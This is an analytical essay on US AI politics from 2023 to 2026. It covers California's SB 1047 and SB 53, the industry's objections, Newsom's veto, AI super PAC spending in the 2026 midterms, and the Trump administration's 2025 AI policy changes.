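Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February. One of its co-sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation that published the extinction statement.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Training Llama 2 had taken less than a hundredth as many operations. The bill also covered versions made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

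Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill's findings mention weapons but not extinction. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The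 bill also protected whistleblowers.

If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that had just passed the cost threshold, this meant:

0.10 × $100 million = $10 million, then 0.30 × $100 million = $30 million

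A court could add damages with no fixed limit. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability on to customers, and a court could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their structure to avoid paying. Investors had reason to worry about these clauses even if they knew nothing of Yudkowsky's warnings.

The bill allowed developers to release open models, but their duty of reasonable care extended to copies that others had altered. If someone downloaded a model, cheaply removed its safeguards and used it in an attack, a court could ask whether the developer's decision to release the model had been reasonable.

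Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly at the request of Anthropic. He removed the penalty for perjury, changed the legal standard that developers had to meet, and dropped a proposed government division that would have received their safety plans (Los Angeles Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). The attorney general also lost the power to sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe (KQED, *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*). Anthropic's chief executive then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill six days after the amendments and stressed its support for federal regulation instead (OpenAI, 2024).

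### What the opponents objected to

Four letters from that August show the range of objections. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), the chamber of commerce urged Assembly members to vote no. Eight trade associations, think tanks and other groups signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, wrote the letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024).

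| Opponent | Extinction | Liability | Open models | Start-ups and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Not mentioned | New civil and criminal liability | Bill favours closed models | Threshold will soon catch start-ups; companies will leave |
| CalChamber | Not mentioned, but calls weapons risks "speculative" | Developers pay for other people's misuse | Developers will stop releasing large ones | Harm spreads to small firms |
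| NetChoice | Cites research that finds no "existential threat" | State should punish misuse, not development | Praised in passing | Compliance costs and less investment |
| House Science Committee Democrats | Bill "heavily skewed" towards "hypothetical existential risks" | Developers pay for other people's misuse | Developers will stop releasing them | Companies may leave California |

All four objected to the liability and the economic cost, and only two mentioned existential risk. The investor with the most at stake listed seven main objections, none about extinction. Lofgren wanted legislators to prioritise discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who also runs an AI investment fund, told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" rather than particular uses of AI.

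Some opponents did not object to the bill's purpose. Mozilla (2024), writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which both publish open models, supported the goal of responsible development but feared the bill would harm the open-source community. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought the bill might concentrate AI in a few large companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Her institute receives money from Google and IBM, but many academics share her worry about open software.

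Several of the objections were wrong or inconsistent. A letter circulated by Y Combinator and signed by more than 130 start-up founders warned that programmers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) points out that the perjury clause instead punished developers who lied to the state. Andreessen Horowitz counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that limit applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and none of those models had been made that way. The firm expected the thresholds to catch more and more start-ups as models grew. The R Street Institute, a think tank that also opposed the bill, published the opposite complaint, that falling computer prices would let a competitor avoid regulation altogether six months later.

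The letters are imperfect evidence of motive because opponents chose arguments that might persuade Democrats in Sacramento, and Andreessen had mocked fear of extinction at length the year before. Opponents also used ridicule outside the letters. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) complained that some opponents regularly called the bill's supporters "doomers" worried about a "science fiction" threat.

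Wiener's reply also contains better evidence for the commercial explanation. He listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, on subjects unrelated to extinction, such as deepfakes, watermarks and automated decisions. He said that a number of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of his colleagues' bills.

SB 1047 attracted more hostility than any of the other bills, according to The Markup, so its opponents' general dislike of regulation cannot be the whole explanation. Its association with extinction may have contributed. But unlike a rule about labelling deepfakes, it would also have exposed developers to liability for what strangers did with their models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said that "liability is alien to tech".

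### The veto and the milder law

The state Senate approved an early version of the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. An encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives the final votes that August as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Opposition had grown in three months. But the bill still passed easily nearly a year and a half after the pause letter, so most Californian legislators had evidently not turned against AI safety.

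Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost, although small, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that it would therefore give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using AI for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

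Newsom did not reject the warnings. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that "safety protocols must be adopted". In May he had said that the state should respond to inventors such as Hinton who called for regulation, though he also advised legislators not to "chase a shiny object". According to the Office of the Governor of California (2024), he signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the month before the veto.

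His stated reasons may not have been his real ones. He objected partly that the bill covered too few models, which is an odd reason to veto it, since the veto left every model uncovered. CalChamber had made the same objection to thresholds based on size, and both he and the chamber mentioned how many of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California (32 by his count, 35 by the chamber's). He had an obvious economic reason to listen to those companies. The NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry, had warned him that losing even a few start-ups would hurt the state because it had a budget deficit and relied heavily on capital gains taxes.

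Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reports that some in the technology industry still opposed the bill and that Wiener was negotiating with them in August 2025. The legislature passed it with votes from both parties, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

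| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, with a yearly outside audit | Publish and follow it |
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release them | No ban on release |
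| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 still addressed catastrophic risk, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's control. Wiener's main concession was to lower the cost to developers. If opponents had mainly objected to the idea that AI might kill large numbers of people, they should have fought the second bill nearly as hard as the first. Their weaker opposition to it is the strongest evidence for the commercial explanation, though other things had also changed. Newsom's experts had recommended most of the bill's contents, models had become more capable, and some opponents hoped that federal preemption would soon override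 state laws.

### Whether the rhetoric produced the bills

Critics of the warnings can accept nearly all of this and still blame the rhetoric. They say that without the warnings, nobody would have written a bill about catastrophes and the companies would have had nothing to fight. Weiss-Blatt connects Hendrycks's prediction of doom to his collaboration with Wiener. She also complains that such bills are vague and that the people who write them ignore the costs.

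The first part of that argument is plausible, since the bill's sponsors included people who had warned of extinction, and Hinton and Bengio campaigned for it. But a legislator could worry about most of the dangers the bill named without accepting their warnings. Someone who thought talk of rogue machines was absurd could still want companies to check whether their models helped people build biological weapons.

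Defenders reply that the industry fights costly rules of every kind. Wiener recalled that technology companies said everyone would leave California when it passed its privacy law in 2018, but that they stayed. The AI Now Institute, a research group that thinks existential risk has had too much attention, similarly says that companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 and then opposed even a narrow bill. It says Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision in fifteen months. A binding bill explains Altman's change better than the warnings do, since he had joined in the warnings himself.

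These accounts are compatible. The warnings probably helped to put SB 1047 before the legislature, and the bill's cost then provoked opposition. In that sense the warnings caused some of the backlash, but by building support for regulation rather than by losing credibility. A movement that wants binding rules can hardly avoid such opposition, but can reduce it by proposing rules that cost less to follow.

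### The radical flank effect

Even if cost explains most of the opposition, calls for a pause could have changed how people saw milder proposals. This would be a radical flank effect. The effect is positive if a movement's extreme wing makes its moderates look reasonable, and negative if it makes the whole movement look extreme. Herbert Haines, who named the effect in the 1980s, found that donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose as more radical groups became prominent.

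Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group can increase support for moderates in the same movement, in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group campaigning for animal rights or against climate change, and about a second group in the same movement. Support for the moderates increased when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by contrast. The researchers did not find this benefit when the second group only had more radical aims.

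Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar effect in a field study, which surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after climate activists from Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with the moderate group Friends of the Earth and support it more, but their support for climate policies did not change. But in six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics made participants less willing to support the movements that used them.

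Campaigners for an AI pause mostly had radical aims and peaceful tactics. PauseAI and StopAI, the best-known protest groups, both describe themselves as non-violent. Judging by the 2022 experiments, their radical demands alone should have done little to help the moderates. The experiments also measured the views of ordinary people, who did not stand to lose money if the moderates won.

The moderates did try to benefit from the contrast with more extreme proposals. In May 2023 Altman rejected a pause but asked for licences, and the senators received him warmly. Supporters of SB 1047 then presented licensing as the extreme option. Wiener told Lofgren that his bill was less invasive than the scheme Altman had recommended. In *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it required no licence.

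There are also signs of a negative effect. By 2024 some campaigners wanted a pause much longer than six months, and a plan called *A Narrow Path* proposed twenty years. Weiss-Blatt described that plan and SB 1047 as part of the same panic. Reporters sometimes made a similar connection, as in the Pluribus News headline *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had to explain that people did not need to believe in a killer AI to support the bill. The Center had published the extinction statement, which made it hard for his organisation to distance itself from the most alarming claims.

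Neither effect seems to have been large. The contrast with licences did not persuade Meta, OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz to support the bill, and the legislature passed it despite the word "doomsday". Newsom's veto message does not mention a pause or the people calling for one.

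## The AI industry's election spending

Companies had lobbied legislators over SB 1047. In August 2025, a group of AI investors and executives, including the bill's opponent Andreessen Horowitz, began spending on elections. They used super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give money to candidates. Within months, people who wanted stricter AI rules had set up their own super PACs. By the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, the two sides had spent about $79 million on 68 races for Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

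Critics of the 2023 warnings count the industry's share of this money as part of the backlash. But the cryptocurrency industry had run much the same kind of campaign in 2024 without any warnings that its product could cause human extinction.

### Fairshake

Crypto's main super PAC, Fairshake, and its two affiliates spent about $139 million on the 2024 congressional elections, according to the article *Fairshake*. Follow the Crypto, a website that tracks such donations, lists Fairshake's three largest sources of money up to the middle of that year as the exchange Coinbase ($46.5 million), the payments company Ripple ($45 million) and Andreessen Horowitz ($44 million). *Cryptobros United*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, counted eight corporate donors to crypto super PACs and found that four had settled or were facing charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates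 financial markets. Ripple was reportedly facing nearly $2 billion in penalties.

Fairshake built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted strict regulation, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and she lost. That November Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a prominent sceptic of crypto, lost his Senate seat. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) quotes Fairshake's announcement: "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." White adds that the group spread modest sums across races its favoured candidates were almost certain to win, which rewarded loyalty to the industry and let Fairshake claim a success rate of 91%. Such a reputation saves money, because a senator who saw Brown lose may drop a bill before anyone runs an advertisement against him.

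### Leading the Future

The AI investors copied this model openly. Their network, Leading the Future, hired Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, to lead it alongside Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant. The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. At OpenAI, Chris Lehane was using the same methods he had used to beat crypto's opponents, according to Transformer (2026).

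Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in commitments. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on election filings, puts the total raised by the network's super PACs at $80.8 million. About 93% of that came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that Brockman later withdrew a further $25 million donation after pressure from technology workers.

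The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) describes filings that total $50.8 million for that year. The larger figure includes affiliated nonprofits, one of which, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprints the founders' press release, in which they promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with the politicians who support them. The release does not mention extinction, AI safety or effective altruism. Vlasto and Moffatt came closer to these subjects when they told the Wall Street Journal about "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment"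 and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and called their network the "counterforce".

They used "patchwork" to mean state laws. Earlier that year, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed and the Senate rejected, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (2025). That November, Leading the Future began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025).

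Meta set up its own committees with similar aims. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project to fight state AI bills that it considered onerous, and then $65 million into one super PAC for Republicans and another for Democrats. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta had also pledged tens of millions of dollars for state races in California. The federal totals exclude Meta's spending on state races, so they understate what the industry spent. According to The Next Web (2026), the central demand of AI companies and their backers was much the same everywhere: a single national framework in place of state laws.

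### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against New York assemblyman Alex Bores and no significant sum against anyone else. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where the winner was almost sure to go to Congress. Common Dreams reports that Think Big called his legislation "ideological".

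Supporters of AI regulation spent even more to defend Bores, including about $15 million from the Public First network, which Anthropic largely funds. But in June 2026 he finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Neither side got what it had paid for. Leading the Future defeated Bores but did not gain an ally. Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say that they "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

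The defeat may still have served as a warning to other legislators, as Brown's did in 2024. But the spending helped the industry's opponents raise money. Public First's nonprofit arm said it had raised $20 million in the ten days around the primary, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's attacks on candidates who favoured regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

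### What the advertisements were about

Very few of the two networks' advertisements concerned AI. NBC News found no reference to it in either network's ads when they started buying airtime for the first primaries of 2026, in Texas and North Carolina. Fortune (2026) reported that the crypto and AI super PACs campaigned side by side in the Illinois primaries that March and seldom mentioned their own industries. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that the ads still rarely mentioned AI on the eve of the general election, by which time the two networks had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races.

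One exception was an advertisement run in Kansas by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that backs the AI industry. It praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate the technology "for their benefit", according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Even this advertisement attacked socialists and did not mention people who fear human extinction from AI.

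Leading the Future's consultants could have broadcast "doomer" as an insult in dozens of districts. They didn't, evidently because they did not expect it to win votes. This fits the polls, in which most people share at least some of the worry. But we can infer little about the donors' motives from this, because Public First avoided the subject just as carefully, and its donors were plainly paying for AI safety. Both networks were buying goodwill from future members of Congress, so they used whatever issue would help their candidate win.

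### Public First and the populists

The Public First network began a few months after Leading the Future, in response to it. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the network, which has a super PAC for each party. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the network from spending the money on elections. Such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigns by paying for a nonprofit's other work. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money.

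Of the groups in this fight, Public First has the closest links to the 2023 warnings. Its backers think that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading laboratories need binding rules. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics see a commercial motive on this side too, arguing that Anthropic is promoting policies that would benefit its own business. The donors do not divide strictly by industry. Chris Larsen co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's largest donors, but he paid for a separate super PAC that supported candidates who wanted AI regulated.

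Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together instead attacked candidates openly over AI. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from employees of AI companies and from unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group, and one of its leaders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage calls both groups populist because they object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. After the election, Guardrails Alliance said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic".

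### The results of November 2026

Gage, using filings up to 6 November, put the industry side's spending at $27.9 million and its opponents' at $44.4 million. The first figure is too low. In the filings that Citation Needed had collected later that month, Think Big had spent $18.5 million, American Mission $16.3 million, and a late addition called Building the Future $2.5 million:

18.5 + 16.3 + 2.5 = $37.3 million

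This counts only Leading the Future's network. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) reports that on 1 December the tracker Gage had used listed $18.8 million for Think Big alone. The industry's opponents probably still outspent it in congressional races, but by much less than Gage's figures suggest.

| Group | Main sources of money | What it wants | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | One light federal law in place of state laws | Lost all three competitive races it had entered, won in safe seats |
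| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for leading AI laboratories | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and education unions | Stronger rules, and less industry money in politics | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Democrats who stand up to the AI industry | All six of its targets lost |

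Leading the Future's largest loss was in South Carolina, where it spent about $5 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The network also spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana and about $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. The spending on Buckhout was for her primary, which she won, so her later loss hardly tested the network's power in a general election.

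It had mostly avoided such tests. Late in October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent and said it was planning for 2028.

Several candidates who favored regulating AI won. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a seat in Congress from San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored a comprehensive AI bill in Colorado, unseated a Republican. Public First had supported both. Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence and had the support of Guardrails Alliance, won a Senate seat in Michigan after a campaign that tied AI to jobs and the cost of living.

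All three are Democrats, however, and Democrats took control of Congress that night, gaining more than 40 seats in the House. The populists' perfect record is less impressive in that light. Their 11 targets were ten people, since both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans. Suppose each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing whatever anyone spent. If their races had been independent of one another, the chance that all nine would lose would be

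0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13

Races are correlated in a wave election because the same national mood affects all of them, so the real chance would have been higher.

The race in Florida's 25th district offers a rough way to separate the effect of party from that of AI policy. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by the pro-safety network Public First. In Alabama's 2nd district, a Democrat beat another Republican backed by Public First, even though the state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans. Both results followed the national swing toward Democrats. Two races prove little, but they are a reason not to read the election as a victory for AI safety.

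Anger over data centres makes the effect of the money still harder to isolate. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, often by approving bans or moratoriums. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though people readily call an issue important when a pollster names it. Democratic campaigns had encouraged the anger. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements against technology companies, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. It estimates that the 2026 advertisements cost $60 million. That estimate may be too high, since Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep running such advertisements, but even half that sum would be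 comparable to what either side's AI super PACs spent.

Most of these advertisements linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption, and only a few warned of AI's dangers. The people who voted against the industry seem to have cared mainly about electricity bills, jobs and construction near their homes, and someone can vote for a moratorium on data centres for those reasons without having any opinion about extinction.

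### Why the donors paid

Fairshake is the best evidence that Leading the Future would have existed without the extinction warnings. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $44 million to protect their crypto investments in the 2024 elections, and the founders gave $50 million to protect AI in 2026. They used the same strategist and structure of paired committees both times. Since they spent nearly as much on crypto, which nobody accuses of endangering humanity, their spending on AI can be explained without the pause letter.

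The timing also suggests a commercial motive. Leading the Future appeared more than two years after the extinction statement, but in the same year that the Senate refused to block state AI laws. States had already led the way on AI regulation, and Congress was beginning to consider its own bills, which the donors hoped to influence, according to CNBC (2026). Meta, whose leaders never signed the statement, said it formed its first committee because of state bills.

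Some evidence does connect the spending to the warnings. Vlasto and Moffatt's "vast force" that wants to slow AI down sounds like the AI safety movement, which Andreessen had been attacking in print since June 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Leading the Future would help counter the case for regulation made by Hinton and Bengio, though he was not quoting its founders. The warnings also affected whom the network could attack, because they had helped put bills about catastrophic risk before legislatures. Without such bills, Bores would not have been the obvious target, and donors in Andreessen's position would probably have chosen a legislator who had written a law on privacy or discrimination.

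The New York primary is the closest thing to a test of what the network objected to. Bores and Lasher both campaigned on AI safety, but only Bores was known for a state law that bound AI companies, and the network spent its $8.2 million against him and nothing against Lasher. It could not sensibly have attacked both leading candidates, and it may have thought Lasher would be less active on the subject in Congress. Still, the choice to oppose Bores fits a fear of state laws better than a grievance about talk of catastrophe, which would have given the network little reason to prefer one candidate to the other.

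## The US government's turn in 2025

Leading the Future's money cannot explain why the federal government turned away from AI safety, because the network began in August 2025, seven months after Donald Trump revoked President Biden's main AI policy. Trump and his officials explained nearly every step in writing, and they gave four kinds of reason. They complained of ideological bias and censorship, wanted growth and less regulation, and wanted to beat China. The fourth kind, which matters most to the backlash argument, was that fear of extinction is mistaken, or that companies spread it to win rules that would protect them from competitors.

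### A campaign promise

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Trump was soon signalling that he would cancel it, according to Fortune (2024). At a rally late that year, he promised both to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, Defense One (2024) reports. The order was open to that kind of complaint because it covered much more than dangerous models. It had led to safeguards on AI in decisions about government benefits, and to a rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes. The duty to report very large training runs, which was closest to the AI safety movement's concerns, was a small part of the order's roughly 110 pages.

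Republican delegates adopted the promise as party policy on 15 July 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. Their platform claimed that Biden's order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" and hindered innovation, and called for AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Grant points out in *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority* that the passage is in the chapter on the economy. The passage gives two reasons for the promise, bias and growth, and mentions neither China nor extinction.

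Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was the 59th of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that he cancelled together in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Others concerned racial equity, drug prices, Arctic drilling and the order of succession at the Department of Agriculture. He cited diversity programmes, open borders and "extremism" on climate as reasons for the cancellations, but gave no reason for cancelling the order on AI.

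Trump gave his reasons three days later in a replacement order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and "global AI dominance" for the country. He told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way, and to write an action plan within 180 days. A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), put more weight on the burden on companies. In it, the White House complained of "onerous and unnecessary government control" and presented the new order as a promise kept.

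Fortune (2025) linked the order's wording to Elon Musk, who was then advising Trump and had warned against "woke AI". Musk had also signed the pause letter, and Hausenloy quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20%. As Musk's case shows, people could object to bias in AI without dismissing the extinction warnings.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance came closer to attacking the warnings themselves. On 11 February 2025 he told the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit, that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The best-known line of the speech is "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

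That line comes from a passage about electricity. Vance had just complained that friendly countries were driving reliable power off their grids, and he then said the future would be won with power stations and chip factories. He was arguing about priorities and did not say the dangers were imaginary. Most of the speech was about growth, and covered European rules that cost American companies money, the energy supply, and jobs. He also mocked image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black, and warned against authoritarian regimes that steal AI, without naming China. Near the end he said that concerns about safety should not all "go out the window".

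He also said that those demanding regulation most aggressively were very often companies that already dominated the market, and that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. Andreessen had made the same argument about "bootleggers" in June 2023. The argument stems partly from the warnings, because Altman and others had warned of disaster and asked for licences in the same months. But a politician could be suspicious of any company that asks for its own regulation, whatever danger it cites.

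Hausenloy interprets the speech as an attempt to balance three groups around the White House: investors who wanted no restraints on AI, officials preoccupied with China, and populists who distrusted Silicon Valley. Some of the populists were more alarmed than most AI safety researchers. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson, one of Trump's most prominent supporters, called AI a threat to civilisation and asked on Joe Rogan's podcast, "Why not just blow up the data centers?" His question resembled Yudkowsky's most ridiculed idea from 2023. The populists had less influence on AI policy in early 2025 than the investors did, but their views are hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of catastrophe generally repelled the right.

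### What the government kept

The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden flaws in foreign models.

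The word "demonstrable" may be an implied criticism of concern about more speculative dangers, such as people losing control of AI. Otherwise, the change was smaller than the new name suggested. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

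In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered. Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser, signed the introduction. They wrote that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compared it to the space race. The plan then called for deregulation because AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

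The plan also calls for the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It would delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks, though CSET, a Georgetown research centre, notes that the guide did not specifically mention misinformation.

Yet several passages could have come from an AI safety organisation. The introduction to one chapter concedes that the "inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and the plan recommends that the military's research agency fund work on understanding and controlling them. It says the most capable models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and calls for government scientists to test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive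 weapons. Research institutions that receive federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The plan calls for enforcement of this rule, whereas earlier practice had relied on suppliers' word. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the recommendations on interpretability, control and testing.

This is close to what Amodei had warned senators about in July 2023. Officials kept the testing of models for mass-casualty weapons risks and cut the material on diversity and misinformation, which the AI safety movement had done little to promote. If they had mainly been reacting against the extinction warnings, the weapons testing should have been among the first things they cut.

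Companies no longer had to give the government their safety test results, and testing became voluntary. The plan presents research on controlling AI mainly as a way to make it dependable enough for military use, and does not discuss the possibility that AI might take power from people. Officials still addressed dangers that resemble familiar national security threats, but paid much less attention to the danger of AI taking power, which had made the 2023 warnings famous.

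### The campaign against state laws

Congress was less willing to deregulate than the White House. Republicans controlled both chambers in the summer of 2025, but the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A few weeks later, the administration proposed in its action plan to steer federal money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules but promised not to interfere with "prudent" ones.

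On 11 December, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an order that Workplace Privacy Report describes as a response to failed attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge those laws in court. The Department of Commerce was to list the laws it considered most onerous within 90 days, and states on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order also asked for a draft federal law to override state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, but none for laws about catastrophic risk.

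He argued mainly that companies could not win a "race with adversaries" if they had to comply with 50 sets of rules. He also accused states of forcing companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. The only state law he described was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. He did not mention California's SB 53, the obvious example of a law inspired by fear of catastrophe, which Newsom had signed only ten weeks earlier.

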